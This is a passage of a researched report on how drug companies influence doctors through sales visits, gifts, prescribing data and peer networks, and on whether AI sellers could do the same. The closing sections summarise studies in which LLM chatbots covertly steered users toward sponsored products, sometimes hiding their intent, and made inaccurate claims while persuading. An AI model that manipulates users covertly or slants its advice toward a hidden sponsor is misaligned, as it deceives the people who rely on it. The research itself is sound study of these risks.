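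The caution is sensible, because measuring responses as changes in share could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a visit doubles a newcomer's odds of choosing the drug, from a starting share of 1%, and raises a regular prescriber's odds by half, from a starting share of 10%. The newcomer learned more, but the newcomer's share rises by about 1 point, to 2%, while the regular prescriber's rises by more than 4, to 14.3%. Marquardt and Ryan derive their predictions for utility and then test them on shares, so heavy prescribers could show bigger responses even if visits worked by informing. The growth over the years has the same weakness, since more doctors were using these drugs in the later years.

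Another worry is that doctors who prescribe a lot of a drug may have more patients who need it. Marquardt and Ryan checked this by measuring each drug's share among its close substitutes instead of among all patients with the disease, and doctors' responses followed the same pattern. They also checked whether new trial results could explain why the effect of visits grew over time. Four of the drugs got new labels during the study, but the effect also grew for drugs whose labels stayed the same.

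Companies also tend to go back to the same doctors, which is harder to explain by arithmetic or by learning. A doctor who heard the presentation last year has little left to learn from it. Yet a visit in one year raised the chance of another the next year by 26 to 59 percentage points, even after Marquardt and Ryan accounted for how much of the drug the doctor prescribed, the doctor's patients and the practice's location. The preference was about as strong when they looked only at doctors who accept visits from some company, so it does not just reflect some doctors turning all reps away.

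For five of the eight drugs Marquardt and Ryan studied, companies favored repeat visits to doctors who already prescribed more of the drug than the expert level. Marquardt and Ryan therefore reject the explanation that repeated visits inform doctors by showing that the company has enough faith in the drug to spend so much on it. If that were the reason, companies would keep returning to doctors who prescribed too little.

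The effect of sales visits also wears off, which counts against learning as the explanation. In Shapiro's estimates for Seroquel, most of the effect was gone after three months. Doctors who have learned that a drug works better than its rivals have no obvious reason to forget it that quickly, but goodwill fades and people do forget brand names.

If learning plays only a small part, *θ* must account for the rest, and it combines several effects. Marquardt and Ryan say the exact mechanism is unclear, but they suggest prestige and brand image. They compare detailing to Coca-Cola and Pepsi advertising during the Super Bowl, when viewers already know what cola is. Free samples may also contribute, but they have no data on samples. Every visit in their data included a meal, usually worth between $11 and $19, so they cannot separate the effect of the meal from that of the conversation.

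### Evidence that doctors do learn

Huang, Shum and Tan (2018), in *Is pharmaceutical detailing informative?*, tested whether doctors learn from sales visits in a case where learning should reduce sales. The cholesterol drug Crestor entered the American market in 2003 with a huge sales campaign. Its label warned that Asian patients had about twice as much of the drug in their blood, and it advised caution with older patients, who are more prone to muscle damage. A visit should raise prescribing equally for all patients if reps only pushed the drug, but less for the patients at risk if reps also passed on the warnings.

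The data cover 227,282 statin prescriptions by 2,400 doctors, from Crestor's approval in August 2003 to the end of 2004. Huang and colleagues compared each doctor's prescriptions before and after the first visit from a Crestor rep. After the visit, Crestor's share of statin prescriptions rose by 5.3 percentage points for patients not covered by a warning, by 2.6 points for patients over 65 and by 2.8 points for Asian patients. When the researchers gave each doctor a separate baseline, the increases shrank to 3.0, 0.9 and 1.2 points, and the gap for Asian patients was no longer statistically clear. Visits raised prescribing of the highest doses to patients not covered by a warning but made no clear difference for the other two groups.

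After a rep visited, doctors prescribed more Crestor to the patients the label warned about, but the increase was smaller than for other patients. Marquardt and Ryan summarize this as a reduction in prescriptions to patients who should not get the drug, which is true only relative to other patients. A sales pitch that only made the drug more appealing would not produce this difference, so either the reps mentioned the warnings or their visits prompted doctors to read the label. Huang and colleagues call their test a very minimal requirement for informative detailing and say they cannot tell whether the reps also exaggerated how good Crestor was.

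Shapiro's study of Seroquel also supports the view that visits work by informing doctors. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that visits slightly shifted prescriptions from unapproved uses to approved ones. Marquardt and Ryan read it as evidence that visits taught doctors about the drug's favorable side effects. Marquardt and Ryan also cite Lawler and Skira, who found that visits promoting the anti-smoking drug Chantix increased after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed its most serious warning. As evidence against this view, they cite Agha and Zeltzer's finding that visits raised the use of blood thinners whether or not guidelines recommended them for the patient.

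In the Seroquel and Chantix cases, what the doctor learned was good for sales, and reps have every reason to pass on such news. They mention bad news less often. In two studies, medical students and doctors sat in on visits and filled out questionnaires afterwards. The reps said what the drug was for in at least 90% of visits, but mentioned side effects in only 27% to 41% and which patients should not take it in 25% to 34%. Researchers who taped 13 presentations in American teaching hospitals in the 1990s rated 11% of 106 statements inaccurate, and the errors favored the promoted drug. So a doctor can learn something true at every visit and still come away with too high an opinion of the drug.

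*Effects of Pharmaceutical Promotion* (2013), a review of this literature, concludes convincingly that drug promotion both informs and persuades. Information probably matters most at the first visit about a drug and much less at the tenth. Huang and colleagues studied the first visit about a newly approved drug. Most of the visits that Marquardt and Ryan studied were repeats, and by two years after a launch only a small fraction went to doctors the company had not visited before. Since companies make most of their visits to doctors who already know the drug, they are probably paying mostly for something other than teaching.

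In *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?*, Azoulay found that trial results and marketing both affected how fast ulcer drugs spread, and that marketing had the larger effect. But companies also marketed harder when they had good trial results to show. Some of the influence of good evidence therefore reaches doctors through reps, so crediting all of the reps' influence to marketing understates the effect of the evidence.

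### Friendship, gifts and promises

Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe the rest of a visit. Ahari sold drugs for Eli Lilly and later testified in support of a New Hampshire ban on selling prescription data, so their article is partly an argument. It also describes in detail what a company trains its reps to do, though it cannot show how much each tactic adds to sales.

Sales visits work first of all because sales reps befriend doctors. Ahari's trainers told him that when he took a doctor out to dinner, "The physician is eating with a friend. You are eating with a client." He rarely mentioned his drugs at these dinners. The friendship alone was enough to affect what many doctors prescribed, and when he needed more, he asked for help with his quota or his career. Fugh-Berman and Ahari think this works because doctors are overworked and feel underappreciated, so they welcome a break with a cheerful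 visitor who brings food. Levin (2013) similarly writes in *Industry Influence Can Be Mediated by Understanding Theory Behind It* that drug marketing relies on food, flattery and friendship.

Gifts add a sense of obligation. They also keep the brand in view, which is why so many doctors used to have a pen, notepad or coffee mug with a drug's name on it. Doctors who prescribed a lot got better presents, such as silk ties or golf bags. Michael Oldani, an anthropologist and former rep whom Fugh-Berman and Ahari quote, describes such gifts as "bribes that aren't considered bribes". Carey and colleagues found that payments of up to $20 had nearly the same effect as payments of all sizes. One would expect a bigger bribe to have more effect, so this looks more like ordinary social obligation, where even a small favor calls for one in return. The finding would also fit if lunches did nothing except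 get reps in to see doctors.

Free samples get reps into the offices of doctors who would rather not meet them. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, companies supply samples only of their most promoted drugs, which are usually the most expensive. A patient who starts on a sample almost always gets a prescription for the same drug. Once a treatment is working, neither doctor nor patient has much reason to change it, so this requires no friendship or persuasion.

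Reps also ask doctors for promises. The company taught Ahari to steer every conversation towards a commitment, such as trying the drug on the next five depressed patients with low energy. Many doctors agreed just to end the visit sooner, thinking it would have no consequences. But the rep could check the prescription records, and would ask awkward questions at the next visit if the doctor had not kept the promise. If a doctor preferred a rival drug, the rep would keep asking why until the doctor gave in and agreed to try the new one on some narrow group of patients.

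Companies also hire doctors to give talks to other doctors. Ahari writes that the main target, rather than the audience, is the speaker, who may prescribe more out of gratitude. While a doctor worked as a speaker, Ahari watched how they answered critical questions and whether their own prescriptions went up.

### Why suspicion gives little protection

Doctors know that reps are selling, and many believe that knowing this protects them. One of the general practitioners interviewed for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* said, "I try to have a filter". Another listened to reps but stayed skeptical because they only talk about the good trials. In *Drug rep creates stir with details on tricks of his trade* (2007), Ahari says that this feeling of invulnerability is false and that reps encourage it. He points to reps' salaries, which companies would hardly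 pay if the visits changed nothing.

Discounting what reps claim, as the general practitioners may well do, guards against only one of the ways a visit can work. A doctor who distrusts every word about a drug can still enjoy the rep's company, remember the brand name, hand out the samples and feel rude for refusing a small request. Doctors who feel immune also have no reason to stop accepting lunch from reps. Skepticism does little about the trials a rep leaves out unless the doctor looks for them.

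### What an AI could reproduce

A human rep who uses AI can still draw on all of these causes. It is harder to judge whether an AI seller or a biased AI adviser can.

Supplying information is the part of a sales visit that an AI can do at least as well as a rep. But if Marquardt and Ryan are right, better explanations would add little for a drug that doctors already prescribe. An AI's advantage should be largest just after a drug's launch, when many doctors have not heard of it or have not read its label.

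AI should also be able to keep a brand in doctors' minds, probably at a much lower cost. A mug on the desk shows the drug's name whether or not a suitable patient is in the room, but software that doctors use while treating patients can show it at the moment they choose a drug. If *θ* is mostly familiarity with a brand, an AI could reproduce much of the effect of repeated visits without any personal bond.

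Obligation is harder for a chatbot to reproduce. A company can have lunch delivered before a chatbot session or let doctors order samples on the same website, and a free tool that doctors rely on every day is a kind of gift. But in Ahari's account, doctors were doing favors for a person. He could say that he was about to miss his quota, and a doctor who liked him would want to help. A chatbot has no quota or career for a doctor to help with. It can ask a doctor to promise to try a drug and then check the prescription data, as Ahari did, but the doctor can close the window without having to face anyone.

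Friendship is the part of the effect least certain to carry over to an AI seller, and I would not count on it. An AI can remember the names of a doctor's children more reliably than any rep, and it never runs out of patience. Barnes took the possibility of persuasive AI companions seriously. But a doctor with ten minutes between patients is in a different position from a lonely person who talks to a companion every evening, and doctors may not enjoy flattery from a drug company's website.

 

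Fugh-Berman and Ahari report that a drug rep's message could work better when office staff passed it on than when the rep talked to the doctor directly, because doctors discount what a rep tells them but don't think to discount the same message from a colleague. A biased AI system doesn't rely on friendship or obligation as reps do, but it has this same advantage. A doctor who consults it as a neutral source has no more reason to be on guard than one chatting with a nurse.

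## Choosing whom to approach and tailoring the message

A sales visit works better on some doctors than on others, so drug companies work hard to learn what each doctor prescribes. They use these prescribing records to decide whom to visit and what to talk about. AI could help with both, although there is better evidence for choosing the right doctor than for tailoring the message.

### Where the records come from

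The law requires pharmacies to record who wrote each prescription, so they have prescribing records to sell to firms such as IMS Health. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Vermont Prescription Data Mining Law* explains that the law also forbids them to sell data that identify patients. The data firms lease reports on individual doctors to drug companies, which must keep the reports confidential. The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) quotes a trial court's finding that drug companies are "essentially the only paying customers" for this service.

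If a report shows that a doctor starts most patients on a rival drug, the rep can bring a comparison of the two. If it shows that a doctor tried the company's drug twice and then stopped, the rep can ask what went wrong.

### Ranking doctors by how they respond

The easiest way for drug companies to use prescribing records is to visit the doctors who prescribe the most, and companies also favor doctors with experience of the drug. But visiting a doctor who prescribes less can add more prescriptions if the visit is more likely to change what that doctor prescribes. Suppose a busy doctor writes 40 prescriptions a month for a class of drugs, and a visit moves 1% of them to the promoted drug. A less busy doctor writes 10, and a visit moves 10% of them. The visit to the busy doctor adds 0.4 prescriptions a month, while the visit to the less busy doctor adds 1.

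The rule that a visit should earn more than it costs also determines how often to go back, because each further visit usually adds less. Suppose the first visit of the quarter adds six prescriptions, the second adds three and the third adds one, and each prescription brings $50 in profit. At $200 a visit, the company should go once, because a second visit would earn only $150. At $40 a visit, it should go three times. If AI makes each contact cheaper, sellers will approach more people and return to the same people more often.

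Companies have not always followed this rule. Chicago Booth's *Marketing Prescription Drugs* describes a study by Manchanda, Rossi and Chintagunta, who used a large American drug company's records to follow a random sample of 1,000 doctors from June 1999 to June 2001. Each month, the average doctor wrote five new prescriptions for the drug studied and received two sales calls and six free samples. The company told the researchers that it called more often on doctors who wrote more prescriptions. Their model accounts for this targeting, because treating the calls as random would have biased the estimated effect.

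One study found that the doctors least responsive to a drug company's sales reps got almost twice as many calls as the most responsive, and that the company was using its reps inefficiently for about half of the doctors. Some doctors may have become unresponsive because so many reps called on them, including reps from rival companies.

The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive describes a marketer who stopped targeting some unresponsive doctors in the top fifth by volume and targeted responsive doctors with lower volume instead. The magazine calls this a winning strategy, but that is weak evidence because the magazine is written for the industry.

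Some of the benefit of a visit comes later. Montoya, Netzer and Jedidi (2010), in *Dynamic Allocation of Pharmaceutical Detailing and Sampling for Long-Term Profitability*, built a model that chooses when to visit as well as whom. They used two years of data on 300 doctors after the launch of a drug for postmenopausal women. The model puts each doctor in one of three states, ordered by how readily the doctor prescribes the drug. Nobody can observe the state, so the model infers it from the prescriptions. A visit can raise prescribing at once, and it can also move the doctor into a higher state for the months that follow. In simplified form:

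*value of a visit = prescriptions added now + rise in the chance of moving up × prescriptions gained by moving up*

Suppose a visit adds half a prescription in the first month and raises the doctor's chance of moving to a higher prescribing state by 10 percentage points. If that state brings 15 more prescriptions over time, the visit is worth 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2 prescriptions, four times its effect in the first month.

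Montoya and colleagues found that visits worked best for winning new prescribers and samples for keeping existing ones. Their model predicted that the company could have raised its profits substantially while cutting its marketing effort by as much as 20%. This was not tested in a trial, but it is plausible because the company had been visiting the average doctor in 87% of months and so had room to be more selective. The finding about new prescribers seems to conflict with Marquardt and Ryan, who found that visits had more effect on doctors who already prescribed the drug. Montoya and colleagues studied a single drug in its first two years, so their result may not hold for others.

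### The Supreme Court and Vermont's law

Three states tried to stop companies from using prescribing records for marketing. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011) compares their laws. New Hampshire banned the sale, for commercial purposes, of data identifying doctors, and Maine let doctors opt out. Vermont's law, passed in 2007, barred pharmacies and insurers from selling the records or allowing their use in marketing unless the doctor consented. The Vermont law also barred drug companies from using the records to market drugs.

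Vermont's legislature argued that prescribing records made sales visits more effective by letting reps choose which doctors to visit and fit the presentation to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". It thought this led doctors to prescribe expensive new drugs too often. Its law still allowed researchers and insurers to use the records, and also funded a program to teach doctors about cheaper treatments. Similar programs in other states used prescribing records to decide which doctors to talk to.

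Data firms and drug companies sued. One federal appeals court upheld the laws in Maine and New Hampshire, reasoning that the states were regulating the sale of a commodity, which it compared to beef jerky. Another appeals court then struck down Vermont's law, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in June 2011 by six votes to three.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that Vermont let almost anyone use the records except companies that wanted to sell drugs. The law burdened particular speakers because of what they had to say, so Vermont needed a strong justification. Protecting doctors' privacy did not provide one, because so many other people could see the records. Protecting doctors from harassment did not either, because they can refuse to see reps. Vermont also argued that marketing strongly influences prescribing, but Kennedy treated this as a reason to reject the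 law, writing that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". Some Vermont doctors had also called visits based on their records very helpful.

Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, considered the law an ordinary business regulation because it only withheld data that the government required pharmacies to collect, and did not stop anyone from saying anything. He pointed out that existing law can stop a car dealer who obtains credit scores for loan applicants from using credit data to find new customers.

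The ruling leaves room for other laws. Vermont did not claim that reps were misleading doctors, and governments have more freedom to restrict misleading advertising. Kennedy also wrote that the state might have had a stronger case if it had banned the sale or disclosure of the records except in narrow circumstances. Such a general privacy rule could probably cover records that companies feed into an AI system. A rule that kept the records only from AI sellers would be open to the same objection that defeated Vermont's law. It's also unclear how much a valid law would achieve, since the majority opinion gives no estimate of how much the records added to sales.

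### Reaching doctors through their colleagues

Some doctors are worth approaching because other doctors follow them. Agha and Zeltzer (2019) measured this influence in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* for three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto. These drugs prevent clots, and their main danger is bleeding. They cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin.

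From 2014 to 2016, drug companies paid doctors about $103 million in connection with the three drugs. Nearly 1.8 million of the payments were for meals or educational items, usually worth less than $15. Another 30,000 or so were speaking and consulting fees, averaging about $2,300. These fees went to fewer than 1% of doctors but made up about two thirds of the money. Companies tended to pay the fees to heart specialists with many colleagues.

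Agha and Zeltzer followed 166,420 primary care doctors and heart specialists, using prescriptions for 40% of Medicare Part D patients. They counted two doctors as colleagues if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients in 2013. Like Carey and colleagues, they gave each doctor a separate baseline for each drug. Paid doctors were already increasing their prescriptions of the drug before their first payment, so Agha and Zeltzer also allowed for that trend and looked for faster growth afterwards. This problem is less likely to affect the results for colleagues, because the company had not picked them for the payment.

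| What happened in a quarter | Usual patients on the drug | Extra patients per quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor got a meal | 1.11 | 0.06 | 5% |
| The doctor got a fee | 5.94 | 0.37 | 6% |
| A colleague got a fee | 1.12 | 0.02 | 1.8% |

The effects add up over time, so two quarters with meals raise a doctor's prescribing by about 10%. To get the full effect of a fee, one has to add up the effects on everyone it reaches:

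*total effect = effect on the paid doctor + number of colleagues × effect on each colleague*

The average doctor who received fees had 62 colleagues. Each quarter in which a doctor received a fee therefore added 0.37 patients in that doctor's own practice and about 1.2 among the colleagues (62 × 0.02 per colleague), more than three times as many. With only 20 colleagues, the total would be about half as large. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that $3,000 in fees brought in $1,600 a quarter through the paid doctor and $5,300 through colleagues.

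The influence seems to spread through shared patients. When a patient comes back from a cardiologist with a prescription for Xarelto, the family doctor may conclude that the cardiologist thinks it is the better drug. A fee had over three times as much effect on colleagues who shared many patients with the paid doctor as on those who shared few. It also affected doctors who were unlikely to be paid themselves. Primary care doctors, only 0.1% of whom got fees, responded to a colleague's fee about as strongly as cardiologists did, relative to how much each group usually prescribed.

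Some of this may come from family doctors renewing prescriptions that a paid cardiologist started, which involves little persuasion. Only about a tenth of colleagues' extra patients on the drug had taken no blood thinner in the previous year. But colleagues started about 2% more of these new patients on the drug, so renewals cannot explain all of the increase.

*Influence of peer networks on physician adoption of new drugs* (Donohue, Guclu and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern among 11,958 doctors in Pennsylvania. When adoption of a new drug among colleagues who shared a doctor's patients rose by 10 percentage points, the doctor's own adoption rose by 5.9% for a blood thinner, 8.3% for a diabetes drug and 7.8% for a blood pressure drug. Colleagues who shared only a hospital with the doctor had no statistically clear effect.

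Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments to doctors raised prescriptions of the three blood thinners by 23% over three years. About a quarter of the increase came from colleagues of the paid doctors. By the end of 2016, annual spending on the drugs was $7.6 billion, and they estimate it would have been $6.2 billion without the payments. They assume that prices and other advertising would have stayed the same.

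Agha and Zeltzer also found that payments led to more prescriptions both for patients who should get the drugs under the guidelines and for patients who should not. They studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and used a standard score to sort them by their risk of serious bleeding. A meal raised the number of patients on any blood thinner by 1.7% in both the high-risk and the low-risk group. If payments had taught doctors to follow the guidelines, prescribing to high-risk patients should have fallen. Agha and Zeltzer also used a second score, which measures how much a patient stands to gain from treatment, and again found no sign that payments brought prescribing closer to the guidelines.

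The colleagues of paid doctors may have been more careful. Each quarter, they prescribed the promoted drug to 0.015 more patients at low risk of bleeding and 0.005 more at high risk, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra prescribing probably helped patients, since only about half of those who should get a blood thinner under the guidelines do. A high bleeding score is a reason for caution, but doctors also have to consider the risk of a stroke.

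A seller could use AI to find well-connected doctors, but ordinary software can already count shared patients. It matters more whether a small nudge from an AI would spread from one doctor to others, and the results for meals suggest it would not. If the effect of meals had spread in the same proportion as the effect of fees, each colleague would have had about 0.003 extra patients a quarter, and Agha and Zeltzer's data rule out an effect that large. The doctors who influenced their colleagues were mostly heavy prescribers whom companies paid repeatedly. An AI adviser tilted toward the seller would not need its influence to spread between doctors, because it can reach the colleagues directly.

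### Tailoring to personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested the common worry that AI will persuade people by fitting its arguments to their personal data. They had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online with another person or with GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. In some debates, the opponent knew a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts and the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

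The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with a human who did not, so it combines the effect of the data with any difference between GPT-4 and a human. The uncertainty is also large, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs that tried to persuade them on a political issue. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

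Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They put the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it into the LLM's instructions. They trained LLMs on earlier conversations along with nine demographic and political facts about each person. They also gave the personal data to a reward model, a second AI that predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will change the person's mind the most. On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. No version added more than one point.

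Other changes to the AI made more difference:

| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model with open-source LLMs | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model with commercial LLMs | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

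Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence raised persuasion by 27%, while personal data raised it by 5%. Telling it to use moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight styles of argument tested, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The claims did not have to be true to be persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another LLM to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims.

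A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. Shapiro estimates that 60% of a sales visit's effect on Seroquel prescriptions remains after a month, but changes in opinion are hard to compare with changes in prescribing.

Personal data can help only if different arguments persuade different people. Suppose an argument about safety moves half the audience by 10 points and the other half by 8, and an argument about cost does the reverse. Choosing an argument at random moves people by 9 points on average, and choosing the better one for each person moves them by 10. If the weaker argument moved people by only 2 points, a random choice would average 6, and choosing the better one for each person would add 4. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results fit the view that people differ only a little in what persuades them.

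### Tailoring to a professional's past decisions

Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI a record of what a professional had decided at work. Such a record could be much more useful than someone's age or politics, because it bears directly on the next decision. A doctor who has never prescribed a drug may want to know which patients should get it. One who prescribed it and then stopped may have done so because a patient had a side effect, and an argument about price would not address that concern.

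Hackenburg and colleagues came closest by giving the LLM each person's opinion and the reasons for it. This information added very little, though it seems at least as useful for choosing an argument as a list of prescriptions, which contains no reasons. But an LLM can ask about someone's reasons during the conversation, so it may not have needed them in advance. It cannot easily find out what a doctor actually prescribes that way.

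Drug marketing provides the better evidence for using past decisions. Montoya and colleagues found that visits win new prescribers and samples keep existing ones. If so, a company can use a doctor's prescribing record to decide which to offer. This tailors the type of promotion to the doctor but leaves the argument unchanged. A reasonable guess is that an AI with prescribing records would gain more from them than the 5% that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personal data, mostly from approaching the right doctors at the right time.

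### How drug companies use AI

Firms that sell AI or advise on it, such as SynthioLabs and Deloitte, say it now helps drug companies choose which doctors to approach and what material to show them. The industry often calls the AI's suggestions the "next best action". Such systems could also prompt a sales call in the week a doctor's prescriptions start to fall, and advertisers can match a message to the question a doctor has just typed.

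No published field experiment appears to show how much any of this changes prescribing. A company could run a simple test by letting the software choose the visits for a random half of its doctors, using its usual methods for the other half, and comparing the prescriptions. Companies already buy the data they would need, but have little reason to tell their rivals what worked.

A company with an AI seller could also test the messages themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, using people's stated opinions as the measure of success. A drug company could instead use what doctors prescribed afterwards, which is the outcome it cares about. One conversation changes prescribing very little, so the test would need many doctors. Suppose doctors write five new prescriptions a month on average, with a variance of about five, as chance alone would produce,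 and a better message adds 4%, or 0.2 of a prescription. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable test needs 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, which is 16 × 5 / 0.2² = 2,000 doctors for each version. A sales force would struggle to give thousands of doctors exactly the same pitch, but an AI that talks to 100,000 doctors could test 50 versions at once.

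## How far AI shifts the judgment of the public and of experts

A drug company that reaches 100,000 doctors with an AI seller gains only if the AI changes what they prescribe. Researchers have tested AI persuasion most thoroughly on members of the public, who argued with an AI about politics or chose a product with its help. Experiments on professionals mostly measure deference, or how readily people follow wrong advice from an AI. Deference is enough for a biased AI adviser to influence decisions, but an AI seller has to persuade people who know that it is selling.

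### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. As in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, participants in the three studies of opinion rated a British policy proposal before and after a conversation. This time they talked with either a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on information.

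| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These are average shifts on a 100-point scale, so a shift of 13 points does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Of those who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

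All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

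When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them disappeared (0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead). The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive a group was, which fits the 2025 finding that an LLM persuades better when it includes more facts and evidence.

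This matters for doctors because they have little time. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read. The sales visits that Mizik and Jacobson studied typically lasted two to five minutes. If doctors gave an AI seller no more time than they give a rep, the AI would probably lose much of its lead, although even the slowed-down AI argued about as well as a coached champion.

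The participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that the persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A doctor would be better at noticing false claims about medicine, at least the plainly false ones, but expertise gives less protection against a long series of true claims that all favor one drug.

AI's lead was also larger among people who disagreed with the proposal at the start. It was 8.7 points for people whose initial agreement was a quarter of the way up the scale and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up, partly because people who already agreed more had less room to move. Drug companies mostly send reps to doctors who already like the drug. If AI's lead is also larger among skeptical doctors, an AI seller might be most useful with them, since reps neglect them.

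### Donations, and what remains months later

People can change their rating of a policy without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

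The AI's advantage came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. Compared with the canvassers, the AI got 6 percentage points more people to give, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because earlier research had found that just giving people more information about an issue does less to move them to act. The message that most improves a doctor's opinion of a drug may therefore not be the one that sells the most of it.

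The canvassers usually raise money by talking to people, so text chat was unfamiliar to them and took away their voice and presence. A drug rep at lunch with a doctor has both, and also provides the meal. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so AI might not outperform a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts. Many reps have that relationship with the doctors they visit regularly.

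In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. One conversation with an AI therefore has at most a small lasting effect, and a seller who wants a lasting change has to repeat the contact, as drug reps do. The researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

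### A chatbot that promotes sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a hidden seller, which is closer to the tilted adviser. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others told a chatbot what they wanted. The chatbot ran on one of five LLMs: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing freely would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

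| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books at the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Sponsored books first in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

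The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any steering, and this fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. With that instruction, it also persuaded fewer people because it dropped some of its more obvious tactics, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page.

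Putting a sponsored book first in the chat had little effect on whether people chose it. Nearly all of the chatbot's influence came from its descriptions. These contained few outright lies, which were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book, and caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in its descriptions of the other books. Conversations in which it played down the alternatives more were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary the tactics at random.

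Similarly, drug reps describe a drug's uses at nearly every visit but its side effects at fewer than half. A fact-checker would find little wrong with such a message. To spot a similar slant in an AI's comparison of two drugs, a doctor would have to notice that one description was warmer and longer, and know both drugs well enough to see what it left out.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and the warning, but this difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the margins of error gives a range from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The people who saw labels also took part about two weeks after those who did not, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment. Still, more than half of the people who saw labels chose a sponsored book after reading that the chatbot would promote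 some titles.

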